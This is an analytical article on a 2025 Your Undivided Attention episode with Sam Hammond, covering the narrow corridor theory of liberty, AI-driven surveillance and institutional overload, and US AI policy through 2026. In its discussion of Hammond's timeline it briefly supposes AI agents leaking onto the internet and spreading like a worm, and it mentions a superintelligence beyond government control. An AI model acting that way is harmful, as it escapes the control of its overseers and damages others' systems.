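# Sam Hammond on Your Undivided Attention: "The Narrow Path" (2025)

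## The episode and the idea of a narrow corridor

*The Narrow Path* is a 48-minute podcast interview about how artificial intelligence may affect government and political freedom. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that works on the social harms of technology, released it on 12 June 2025 as episode 112 of its show Your Undivided Attention. Aza Raskin and Daniel Barcay interview Sam Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that wants technology to advance faster.

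Barcay says in the Center for Humane Technology's transcript that many guests who discuss AI on the show work on safety or reducing harm, whereas Hammond has what some would call an "innovation first" approach. Raskin wanted the conversation partly because of this difference. He thinks that he and Hammond, despite their different worldviews, agree on the biggest point, which is that AI is heading towards either a few states and companies with enormous power or a chaos that nobody can control.

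Hammond concludes that AI could tip a free society into despotism, by giving security agencies new ways to watch people, or into disorder, by giving ordinary people and firms abilities that only intelligence services used to have. He argues that government must therefore adopt AI and rebuild its own procedures quickly, with limits that protect civil liberties, or it will lose many of its functions to private services.

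### From anarchist to defender of the state

Barcay introduces Hammond as a former accelerationist (someone who wants technology to progress as fast as possible). Hammond prefers the label "techno-realist". His politics have moved further than his view of technology. On the podcast he calls his younger self a hardcore libertarian. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, he writes that he was an anarchist through his teens. He read libertarian anarchists and futurists online, and in 2015 he moved from rural Canada to Washington for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a research centre popular with libertarians.

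He gave up on anarchy because he decided it would not last. If states disappeared, small self-governing communities would be easy to conquer. They would merge with their neighbours, harmonise their laws and sign treaties with their remaining enemies, and the world would soon have governments again.

Many libertarians treat property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom as things people naturally have until a state takes them away. Hammond came to see them instead as recent Western constructions that grew out of stronger states. Medieval liberty, so far as it existed, was a lord's freedom to run his own estate. Individual rights needed courts that applied the same law to everyone, and those courts needed a central government that could tax and staff a bureaucracy.

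Printing helped to make such governments possible, according to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The press made it easier for officials to keep records just as a growing merchant class wanted somebody to enforce property rights and contracts, and power moved to the centre. Limits on that power came later, after the wars of religion, which Hammond thinks the press arguably set off. In England, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 established Parliament's sovereignty and limited the monarch's power.

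This story is plausible but loose. Presses also ran in countries that stayed despotic for centuries, so printing alone can't explain why a stronger state led to liberty in one place and oppression in another. Hammond turns to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain the difference.

### How the corridor works

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set out their theory in the book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They take the word Leviathan from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for an all-powerful sovereign. A despotic Leviathan is a state so strong relative to society that it suppresses freedom. An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. People without a state are not free either, because their communities limit violence through restrictive customs. Acemoglu and Robinson call these customs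 the "cage of norms", as MIT News explains. Even a critical review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the cage probably one of the most serious arguments against anarchy.

Liberty lasts only in between, under what the book calls a "shackled" Leviathan, a capable state that an organised society keeps in check. As the state grows more capable, society has to keep organising better to restrain it, and a better organised society then asks more of the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run just to stay where she is.

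The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to expand. The right balance also depends on a country's history and culture, which makes it hard to import institutions. A new technology can shift the balance from outside. Bullock and colleagues call the result "meta-stable", meaning that it can last a long time but isn't guaranteed to.

Hammond's favourite illustration compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, which both have mountains and clans. Switzerland has 26 highly autonomous cantons and routinely comes first in rankings of freedom and human development. In Afghanistan, insurgents can retreat to the hills and clan loyalties get in the way of impersonal law. The state stayed weak, and the Taliban provided order as a last resort. Hammond uses the comparison to argue, against his own earlier libertarian views, that a decentralised state can still be strong. However, the Taliban had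 already ruled in Kabul for two years when he published the example, and their government is repressive. Afghanistan is therefore a better example of how an absent Leviathan can lead to a despotic one than of an absent Leviathan alone.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned the theory into a formal model for the *American Political Science Review*. An elite controls the state and builds up its capacity, *s*. Society builds up its own capacity, *x*, which means its ability to organise and act together. Both capacities decay without fresh investment. The two sides contest the country's income, and the elite win if

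*s* ≥ *x* + σ

where σ is a random number that is as likely to favour one side as the other. The winner takes everything. Extra capacity is therefore worth most when the sides are close, since that is when a little more could decide the contest. A side far ahead will probably win anyway and a side far behind will probably lose anyway, so both invest less. Capacity also costs more to build from a low base. A country's first tax office, for example, has to train and post its staff before it collects much.

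Some made-up numbers show where this leads. Each side's capacity runs from 0 to 1, and the marginal value of extra capacity is 1 minus the gap between the two sides. The marginal burden of holding capacity steady is 0.3, and a side below 0.4 bears an extra burden equal to its distance below that level.

| Start | Value of extra capacity | Cost to the state | Cost to society | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
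| State 0.7, society 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Both grow to 1 |
| State 0.7, society 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Society falls to 0, state settles at 0.7 |

The first row shows what the article calls an inclusive state and the book calls a shackled Leviathan. The second shows a despotic state. Swapping the two sides in the second row gives a weak state, with society at 0.7 and the state at 0. A small difference at the start decides which kind of state a country gets. The despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one, because an elite without a rival has little reason to keep building it.

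Acemoglu and Robinson test the idea on Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, with war as the common shock. The Habsburg threat pushed the Swiss cantons, which already had assemblies and sworn alliances, to pool their strength. In Prussia, the Thirty Years War helped the ruler break the representative Estates. In 1653 Frederick William won 530,000 thalers from them over six years and the right to collect the money himself, and he soon began to tax without asking them. In Montenegro, the clans fought the Ottomans continually and still refused to accept a central state. Acemoglu and Robinson put tax revenue in 1860 at about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. The Swiss figure is shaky because recorded federal revenue was only 1.8%, and they scale it up using data that start in 1965, in which cantons and towns collect several times as much as the federal government.

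The width of the corridor in the model also depends on how impatient the two sides are. If both look far enough ahead, the weak and despotic outcomes disappear and every country ends up inclusive. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic because ruling families die out and lose wars.

In the basic model, the incentive to invest depends on the gap between the two sides. A technology that strengthened state and society equally would not push a country out of the corridor, and it might help by lifting a weak side out of the early stage, when investment is hardest. Hammond's statement that AI empowers both is therefore not enough to show danger, because one side would have to gain more, or gain first. He does argue this in *AI and Leviathan*, where he expects AI to spread much faster through private firms than through government, and so to weaken liberal states relative to everyone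 else.

The economist Avinash Dixit reviewed the book in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021), published in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He admires its theme and historical sweep but objects that "state" and "society" are too coarse, because each contains groups that compete and form alliances across the state-society divide. He adds that some historical cases contradict the thesis. The 2022 article does not cite Dixit or address his objection to the coarse categories. It represents the elite as one player and society as another, though its predictions are specific enough to test.

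Dixit's complaint applies more strongly to Hammond than to the original theory. Acemoglu and Robinson define society's capacity as collective action, such as assemblies, strikes, protests and voting. Hammond's example on the podcast is a private individual with the power of a CIA or Mossad agent. Such a person may weaken the state without making society any better at restraining it, and could just as easily use that power against the neighbours. The same is true of a company that takes over a public function. Hammond counts all of this as part of society's power, though the theory gives him little reason to.

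### The hosts' narrow path

The "narrow path" in the episode's title comes from a TED talk that Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave in Vancouver on 9 April 2025, although Hammond credits the phrase to Acemoglu. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) sorts AI policies along two axes. "Let It Rip" means open-sourcing and deregulating AI so that everyone gets its power, which would probably lead to chaos. "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few trusted companies or a state, which would probably lead to dystopia. The narrow path runs between them and matches power with responsibility at every level.

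Raskin, who had met Hammond at a conference in Berkeley the year before, says on the podcast that Harris's talk borrowed a little from the one Hammond gave there. He thinks Hammond also took material on surveillance from the Center's earlier talk, *The AI Dilemma*. By the end of the interview, Raskin uses "path" and "corridor" interchangeably.

The corridor is an explanation of why some countries are free, where state and society stay in balance because each keeps pushing against the other. Harris's path is a recommendation about who should hold a technology, and it depends on agreement rather than a contest. He wants enough people, in enough countries, to recognise that the current course is unacceptable and then coordinate on another. He also warns that AI itself may not be controllable by anyone, a danger that has no counterpart in the corridor.

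### The package deal and the surfer

Hammond bases his expectation of upheaval on the Industrial Revolution. He cites the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (misspelled "Gergen Murkowski" in the transcript) for the "hockey stick" curve of economic growth, which is almost flat for most of history and then nearly vertical from about 1800. He calls this the first singularity. Nobody in 1611, when the King James Bible came out, could have foreseen railways and telegraph networks. Hammond expects artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks, to change institutions as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time.

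In Hammond's account, ideas about free markets set off the Industrial Revolution, and the new technologies then caused harms that only government could handle. Government grew as a result, first adding bureaucracies to protect public health and safety, and then welfare states to compensate people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. He calls this a "package deal" because a society can't have the economic growth without the institutions.

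Hammond attributes the idea to the economist Tyler Cowen, but Cowen's argument in the Cato Unbound essay *The Paradox of Libertarianism* (2007) is different. Cowen writes about the United States since the 1970s, when lower inflation and lower taxes made the country richer. He argues that richer people can afford more government, and that they ask for more of it when it works better. He doesn't mention the Industrial Revolution. Hammond's version is closer to another Cowen paper, "Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?", from which Econlib (2012) printed highlights. That paper tries to explain why Western governments typically took no more than 5% of national output before the late nineteenth century but 40 to 50% in the twentieth.

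Hammond gives better evidence in his 2023 essay. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied how railways and telegraph lines spread across the United States between 1817 and 1905, reaching some places earlier than others. They found that the federal bureaucracy grew where it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. This is good evidence that technology makes a larger state possible, but it doesn't settle whether technology makes one unavoidable.

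Barcay dislikes the phrase "package deal" because he worries it leaves out human agency. He agrees that technology changes society deeply, but he thinks people can handle these transitions "radically better or radically worse". Hammond replies with an analogy to surfing. Some surfers are better than others, but none of them can go anywhere without a wave. In the same way, human choices matter a great deal at some moments in history, but there are also larger forces that nobody controls.

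Hammond also recounts an exchange at a Foundation for American Innovation event in 2024, where the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Kevin Roberts, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, about superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. (Hammond remembers a gala, but the listing for *Dwarkesh Patel: Tech and the American Republic* places the two at the "Reboot" conference in San Francisco.) Patel suggested that superintelligence might bring economic growth of 10% a year or more and also send humanity down a post-human branch of evolution. Roberts loved the growth but, as a Christian conservative, wanted no part of post-human evolution. Hammond concludes that Roberts may not be able to choose one without the other.

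Hammond's image of the surfer doesn't answer Barcay, who never denied that there is a wave. Barcay said that people can ride it well or badly, and Hammond concedes this by allowing for better and worse surfers. The image does add a point about timing, which is that a reform that is hopeless in one decade may be easy in the next. But it doesn't help with the question Barcay needs answered, of which consequences of AI come bundled together and which ones people could refuse.

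Raskin presses Hammond on this by asking what a failed Industrial Revolution would have looked like. Hammond says nuclear war, or a Europe under the Nazis or the Soviets, and calls it kind of miraculous that humanity has not blown itself up. But this means the same machines could have supported very different societies, so the package was much looser than the phrase suggests. The corridor theory supports this too, since one war helped make Prussia despotic while other wars drew the Swiss cantons together. Harris gives examples of people deliberately removing one item from a package, including the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with the hole in the ozone layer, though he admits that AI is much harder.

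The Roberts story is the weakest part of the reply. It assumes that very fast growth and a post-human future arrive together, but later in the interview Hammond agrees with Barcay that building a single superintelligence is a choice.

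## How AI could strengthen surveillance and overwhelm public institutions

Hammond uses a thought experiment in Part I of *AI and Leviathan*, on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, to show how a new technology can upset a society. Everyone suddenly gets cheap X-ray glasses that look like ordinary ones and can turn a dial to see through walls and clothes. Some uses would be wonderful, such as spotting a lump on a friend's thyroid early enough to treat it. But nobody would have privacy at home any more, because people designed their walls and clothes to block only visible light.

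Hammond describes three ways society could respond. People could change their norms, embracing nudism and getting used to life without privacy. They could protect themselves with lead underwear and X-ray-proof walls. Or the government could ban or restrict the glasses, which would mean inspecting eyewear and punishing violators.

It might seem simpler for everyone to agree not to use the glasses. Hammond thinks that agreement would fall apart because it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking a deal that everyone would be better off keeping. Some made-up scores for one person, where higher is better, show the problem:

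| | Others leave the glasses off | Others wear them |
|---|---|---|
| You leave them off | 3 | 1 |
| You wear them | 4 | 2 |

You score one point more by wearing the glasses, whatever the others do. Everyone else reasons the same way, so everyone ends up with 2 when they could all have had 3. A threat of punishment could change the scores, but the glasses look like any other pair, so the government would need surveillance of its own to find out who is wearing them and enforce the agreement.

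The scores depend on people gaining something by spying on each other. Hammond writes in the same essay that most people aren't sociopaths, and someone who gains nothing from looking through walls has no reason to break the agreement. But the agreement would still fail, because a few voyeurs would be enough to make everyone else want thicker walls.

In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, Barcay says he wants to avoid three "bad outcomes": chaos if everyone has the glasses, dystopia if only the government has them, and the collapse of social norms if people just adapt. Hammond expects some mixture of his own three responses, and rules out only that nothing changes. Barcay's list leaves out Hammond's lead underwear and thicker walls, which restrict freedom the least and which Hammond would most like to encourage. In the essay, Hammond suggests that speeding up defensive uses of AI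 may be the best hope of making protection the easiest path.

### The push towards control

Hammond says the glasses are barely a metaphor, since AI can already identify people by the way they walk and work out what they are typing from the sound. Governments can only regulate what they can measure, and until recently people had to do most of the monitoring. In an example from Bullock and colleagues, police look through CCTV footage by hand after somebody reports a crime, but an AI model could watch every camera all the time.

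Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to make governments enforce existing rules more strictly and watch parts of life that they now ignore. The extreme case is "perfect enforcement", where the state punishes every small offence. This could be oppressive even if no law changed, because many laws work well only when officers use discretion.

Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's 2022 recall of its self-driving software. They write that the software learned from data on human driving to roll slowly past stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do, and that regulators then held it to a standard that would seem draconian for people.

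But the software didn't learn to do this. Tesla designed the rolling stop as a feature that drivers could turn on in the settings, according to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). According to the filing, a car would roll through at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and only if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Neural networks replaced the hand-written code that controlled the car only in 2024, with version 12 of the software, as CleanTechnica's *At Last* (2024) explains.

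NHTSA met with Tesla twice in January 2022, and Tesla then decided to disable the feature in 53,822 cars with a software update, so the agency didn't have to catch any drivers. Total enforcement may not need a camera on every street if a regulator can deal directly with the company that wrote the software.

Automated enforcement can also be very uneven. Bullock and colleagues describe an automated system at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, that starts audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The system targets them because basic software can check their simple returns, and Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of the audits. Better AI could also check the complicated returns of the rich, so more monitoring might be fairer in this case.

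A government that wants to oppress people also needs many officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse, leak information or stall. Bullock and colleagues warn that if AI agents did the officials' work, very few people could end up in control, which they consider incompatible with a free society. This may be a bigger danger than surveillance cameras, since it would remove a check that exists even in states with weak courts.

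Hammond thinks governments could react to AI misuse even if only a few people are responsible. He borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", in which a small group sets the rules for everybody. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, for example, but many shared spaces ban peanuts. On 11 September 2001, 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, and American society responded in all three of the ways it might respond to the glasses. The government fortified airports and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, and the public got used to the new security.

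Hammond thinks this was an overreaction. He cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. If it was an overreaction, the example is better evidence of how frightened governments behave than of how much surveillance the threat required. It also supports Barcay's side of the argument about human agency, because a calmer government could have done less.

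The rarity of attackers also creates a practical problem for surveillance. Hammond writes that AI can turn a snapshot of a face into a lie detector that is more than 93% accurate. If an airport screened 100,000 travellers, 10 of whom were lying about a plot, a detector that was right 93% of the time about both liars and honest people would catch about 9 plotters and wrongly flag about 7,000 innocent people. With the 99.999% accurate detector he imagines in Part II, false alarms would fall to about one. Mass screening could therefore be useless or extremely powerful depending on the error rate, and a detector that works well in a demonstration could still fail at an airport.

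Hammond says that "some kind of surveillance state" is probably inevitable, and that the question is what limits people put on it. He adds that he isn't calling this good or bad. Raskin goes further and says that AI makes total surveillance inevitable, which is odd because his co-host had just objected to people who call the effects of technology inevitable.

As evidence, Raskin says that AI lets Wi-Fi routers see through walls, and that companies such as Nokia and Ericsson talk about using 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, as a sensor that could read heart rates and tiny facial expressions. Hammond makes a narrower claim about Wi-Fi, writing that AI can extract a kind of X-ray vision from the way people disturb the signals in a room. Raskin's claims about 6G concern what companies hope to build. Even if they succeed, somebody would still have to store the readings, match them to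 names and get permission to use them, and a law could restrict each step.

Two things could keep the state from gaining this power. One is that people can use AI to hide. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to see more while others use it to create synthetic identities and tangled finances. The other is constitutional rights, but these may only shift surveillance to the private sector. In Part II, also on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, Hammond points out that the Fifth Amendment protects Americans from being forced to incriminate themselves to the government but doesn't bind most private organisations. Federal law stops employers from forcing workers to take lie detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it once a secret recording of a worker's face could be used to detect lies.

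### The push towards disorder

Hammond's argument that AI could cause disorder depends on AI spreading faster through companies than through government. Bullock and colleagues offer some evidence that government adoption is slow. The federal government's inventory of its AI projects, which began in 2023, listed more than 1,000, but most of them produced or simplified data, or helped a human make a decision. The inventory lacked AI agents that carry out varied, complicated tasks by themselves.

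Buying the technology doesn't solve the problem either. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested an AI system for finding fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. They also report that employers' restrictions and a need for training hold back the use of ChatGPT at work. Companies have some of the same problems as government, so examples of slow agencies don't establish how large the gap between the two is.

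Hammond expects the gap to matter most where people make legal requests. If everybody had an AI lawyer, he says, people could sue each other constantly and overwhelm the courts. He compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers send a website so many requests that it stops working, though the courts could be overwhelmed without anyone intending to attack them.

A court that can decide 1,000 cases a year can keep up with 950. But if AI raises the number of new cases by 20%, to 1,140, the backlog grows by 140 every year. After five years, 700 cases are waiting, more than eight months of work. Legal fees and tedious forms used to keep many people out of court, and a court that unknowingly relied on these barriers could quickly be in trouble.

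AI could also help people settle disputes without going to court. Bullock and colleagues think AI agents could lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, gathering information, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. If two neighbours' AI lawyers predict the same verdict, the neighbours have little reason to go to court. More court filings would therefore support Hammond's argument only if AI caused the increase and courts couldn't keep up, even by using AI themselves.

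Hammond expects private services to take over if courts and agencies can't cope. In Part III, also on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, his model is the airport, which he calls a mini surveillance state that people opt into. He argues that private companies can run such places well because they compete, protect their reputations and can exclude people, and because anyone who dislikes the terms can leave. But in Part I he notes that travellers must sign away certain rights or take the bus. People crossing an ocean have few practical alternatives to flying.

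Disorder wouldn't necessarily mean less surveillance. Hammond describes private neighbourhoods with facial recognition and predictive policing, and private cities that search cars at checkpoints. Both of his bad futures involve a lot of surveillance, and they differ mainly in whether a government or a landlord conducts it.

Hammond also thinks disorder could lead directly to a despotic state, because governments that realise AI threatens their sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down. He therefore argues that people who release powerful AI to everybody, hoping to protect freedom, could hasten the despotism they fear if dangerous uses spread faster than defences.

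### Did Uber replace the taxi commission?

Uber is Hammond's main precedent for private services taking over. Cities used to license taxis partly because a passenger on the street couldn't tell a good driver from a bad one. Apps connected riders and drivers directly and used ratings to check quality. Hammond writes that in New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms.

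The starting figure is about right. Dey, Tirtha and colleagues (2022) report 450,000 taxi trips and 60,000 app trips a day in 2015, so taxis made 88% of those trips. By the first half of 2018 their share was 35%, based on daily averages in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018). In 2019 the apps had 74% of all for-hire trips, according to *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*, so taxis had at most 26%.

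Taxis still had about 15% of trips in 2024. They completed over 41 million trips that year, according to the commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*, while the apps completed over 239 million, according to officials' testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *tlc industry overview and trip statistics* (2025). Hammond's 10% might be right for 2020, five years after 2015, but that year was unusual because the pandemic had begun. In normal years the fall was smaller and slower than he suggests, though still dramatic.

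His claim about who governs the market is much weaker. The apps set their own fares, whereas the commission sets taxi fares. But a 2018 law let the commission limit the number of for-hire vehicles. In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026), it again refused to issue more licences, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Since 2019 it has also set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. When the companies got around the pay rules by locking drivers out of their apps, the commission wrote new rules against lockouts.

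The commission approved twelve packages of rules in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). About 70% of the vehicles it licenses now work with Uber or Lyft, the only two left of the four big app companies that operated in 2018. Taxis also receive requests through the apps, including more than 800,000 Manhattan ride requests from Uber in a single month.

Uber beat the taxis, but the taxi commission survived and gained new powers over Uber. This looks more like the Red Queen race in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, where state and society keep responding to each other, than like a private body replacing a public one.

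### When the law itself is slow

Hammond also imagines an "Uber for drug approvals". He draws on an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about how thousands of AI scientists working in parallel could make a century of discoveries in a decade or less. New drugs would then reach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) far faster. The FDA approves drugs after three phases of clinical trials, in which researchers compare treated patients with a control group. Hammond thinks computer models of the human body could one day predict a drug's effects well enough to make these trials unnecessary.

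He doesn't blame the FDA's staff, who he says can see this coming. He says the trial process is written into law, so the FDA can only adapt as fast as Congress passes new legislation. AI could help an overloaded court work faster, but it can't let an agency skip a step that the law requires.

The comparison with Uber is poor here because patients can't judge a drug the way passengers can judge a driver after a ride. A patient who recovers after taking a pill doesn't know whether the pill caused the recovery, so trials need a control group, which star ratings can't replace. Hammond himself says researchers would first have to check the computer models against real people, so the trials would have to continue for some time even if Congress acted quickly. A private company could run such checks, but someone would still have to stop it from approving bad drugs for money.

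### The default timeline

Part III gives a timeline of what Hammond thinks would happen if the US government changed little or not at all. He offers it as informed speculation for planning and calls the result "techno-feudalist".

| Years | What Hammond expects |
|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | AI produces most online content. Companies automate office work. AI malware spreads, and governments rush to nationalise computing and telecoms. |
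| 2028–2031 | AI matches people on most tasks by 2029. Office workers lose jobs, and AI lobbyists flood Congress with messages. |
| 2032–2035 | Lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and disputes move to private AI judges. New drugs get stuck at the FDA. The IRS audits far fewer people. |
| 2036–2039 | Robots become cheap. Families leave public schools, and neighbourhoods run their own surveillance. |
| 2040 onwards | Cities become company towns. Much of America is in anarchy, with pockets of prosperity. |

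The predictions for the first period, which has one year left, vary in precision. The claim that the "vast majority" of online content would be synthetic could be true of all the pages on the internet but not of the pages people read. Hammond compares the economic effect to the wave of downsizing in the late 1990s but doesn't estimate how many jobs would be lost. His malware forecast is more precise. He expects several AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, reminding experts of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. AI-written phishing emails wouldn't fulfill this forecast, and neither would an agent that broke into one company without spreading further.

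Hammond's essay doesn't predict court overload until 2032, so his timeline could still be right if courts are coping in 2026. If AI were already causing them to struggle, it would mean he was too cautious. The same reasoning applies to the agencies he expects to lose track of the economy. On the podcast he describes these dangers without dates, which makes them sound closer than they are in the essay.

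The timeline ends around 2045 with engineers in a private city in California switching on a superintelligence that no government is strong enough to stop. Hammond argues that the order of the risks matters because earlier, milder disruption could destroy the institutions people would need later. But he reaches this conclusion by assuming that the government hardly adapts for two decades. In the one precedent he works through, the regulator did adapt, though slowly. Uber came to New York in 2011, and the city didn't limit the number of cars until 2018.

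## How Hammond would change government

Hammond says on the podcast that if he could wave a magic wand, he would put the leading AI labs under stricter oversight, with safety rules written for powerful AI. At the same time, he would declare a "jubilee", a word for a general cancelling of debts, on existing regulations in most other sectors.

He had already paired the two in his *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), a list of short claims that first appeared in his newsletter, Second Best. The Foundation for American Innovation also published the list.

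### Strict with the labs, lenient elsewhere

In the theses, Hammond defends requiring labs to test and disclose the results of any training run that costs more than $100 million. He doesn't think this would keep competitors out, because a million dollars of testing would add only 1% to the cost of a $100 million run. He would use training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, to decide which labs the requirement covers, because it is simple to measure and roughly tracks what the model can do.

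A later paper that Hammond co-wrote gives a reason to doubt how long a compute threshold would work. In it, Bullock and colleagues report that improvements made after training, such as better prompting and access to tools, often help a model as much as five times more training compute would, and often cost less than 1% as much as the training. A model that cost $30 million to train might then match a $150 million one on some tasks without crossing the threshold. Hammond calls compute thresholds a temporary measure, which seems right.

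Governments could instead regulate how people use AI. Hammond thinks this sounds friendlier to business but reaches much further, and he gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one* (2024), arguing that checking everyone's use of AI leads towards universal surveillance, whereas rules for labs leave users alone. This is a good reason for anyone worried about a despotic Leviathan to watch a few companies closely.

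Hammond wants the jubilee because he thinks laws on health, finance and education slow AI more than AI laws do. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans has to follow rules on medical devices, privacy, licensing and payment, most of them older than the technology. He also wants to loosen these old laws because he expects cheap monitoring to make them harsher in practice.

Mowshowitz agrees with 71 of the 95 theses, including the one that combines targeted oversight with broad deregulation, and he agrees that older laws are the bigger barrier to commercial AI. But he says the same combination would be the best policy even if AI didn't exist. This weakens Hammond's case a little, because it gives readers who don't already favour deregulation less new reason to support it. Hammond also thinks it unwise to write comprehensive AI laws while the technology is changing so fast. Mowshowitz replies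 that they can't be put off for long because government is so slow.

A jubilee would itself be a comprehensive change in the law at a very uncertain time. Hammond says he doesn't want total deregulation, only to remove rules that no longer fit, but on the podcast he doesn't say which rules would go or who would choose. Unlike cancelling a debt, which costs the lender, cancelling a safety rule can hurt patients or borrowers who had no say. Hammond himself says that governments added agencies during the Industrial Revolution because new machines caused new harms. If AI is similar, many old rules will need replacements, and a country that cancelled the old rules before writing new ones could spend years with the weak state he fears.

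### The moratorium on state AI laws

Raskin mentions a provision then before Congress that would have stopped American states from making their own AI rules. The House had passed a ten-year version in May 2025 as part of a huge tax bill. Hammond thinks the idea is based on the mistaken belief that AI-specific laws are holding AI back. But he shares some of its supporters' worries. In his theses, he asks states to avoid a patchwork of incompatible AI safety rules and to modernise their agencies.

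The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July 2025, less than three weeks after the episode came out. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were trying again by November.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic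 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law. The original was due to take effect at the end of June 2026, but the governor signed the replacement in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. The episode partly supports Hammond's diagnosis, because one of the country's best-known AI laws can't have slowed AI much before it applied to anyone. But it doesn't show that such laws would be harmless once in force.

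Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the override covers laws on AI development, and that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

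The pair's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules, Broadband Breakfast reports. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so her version may have the better chance there.

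The June draft resembles half of Hammond's plan in that it combined audits of the top labs with relief from other rules, but the relief was from state AI laws, which he thinks matter less. The FRONTIER Act explicitly keeps generally applicable law, which includes much of what he would remove.

In 2024, Mowshowitz defended SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. He thought states should ideally leave AI safety to the federal government, but that somebody had to act while Congress wouldn't. His main worry was that California might keep its own rules after a federal law passed, which floor preemption would allow.

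### Tools, footpaths and fast followers

Hammond's plans for government begin with a modest step: helping members of Congress use AI to read bills. Members often have only a day or two to read a bill, and the 2025 tax bill ran to more than 1,000 pages. He wants them to be able to ask an AI what a bill does for their state, or whether a harmless-looking clause could serve another purpose. Hammond says most of the congressional offices he talks to already use ChatGPT regularly, in violation of their own guidelines.

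The Senate has since made some of this legitimate. In March 2026 its Sergeant at Arms approved ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for official work, according to Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*. Staff still can't use AI agents such as Claude Code, because Senate policy forbids tools that can access internal drives, email or chats on their own. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*, points out that these agents are at the centre of the debate on AI safety.

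Other parts of the federal government have also bought chatbots. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would offer each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The next month the House announced a trial of Copilot for thousands of its staff. Cheap licences make the tools available, but they aren't evidence that agencies make better decisions.

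Hammond wants officials to be allowed to experiment before anyone writes detailed rules. He compares this to waiting to see where people walk across a university lawn before paving paths, instead of guessing where the paths should go. The Senate did roughly this with chatbots when it approved a kind of tool that staff were already using.

The comparison works less well for decisions about the public, because an agency that tries out a bad system for approving benefits can leave other people without money, while someone who takes a bad route across a lawn mostly inconveniences themselves. Officials could safely experiment with summaries and searches long before they let a system decide claims. Barcay raises a similar worry when he asks how to tell when a technology is ready for the most important parts of government, and Hammond admits that his answer will sound contradictory.

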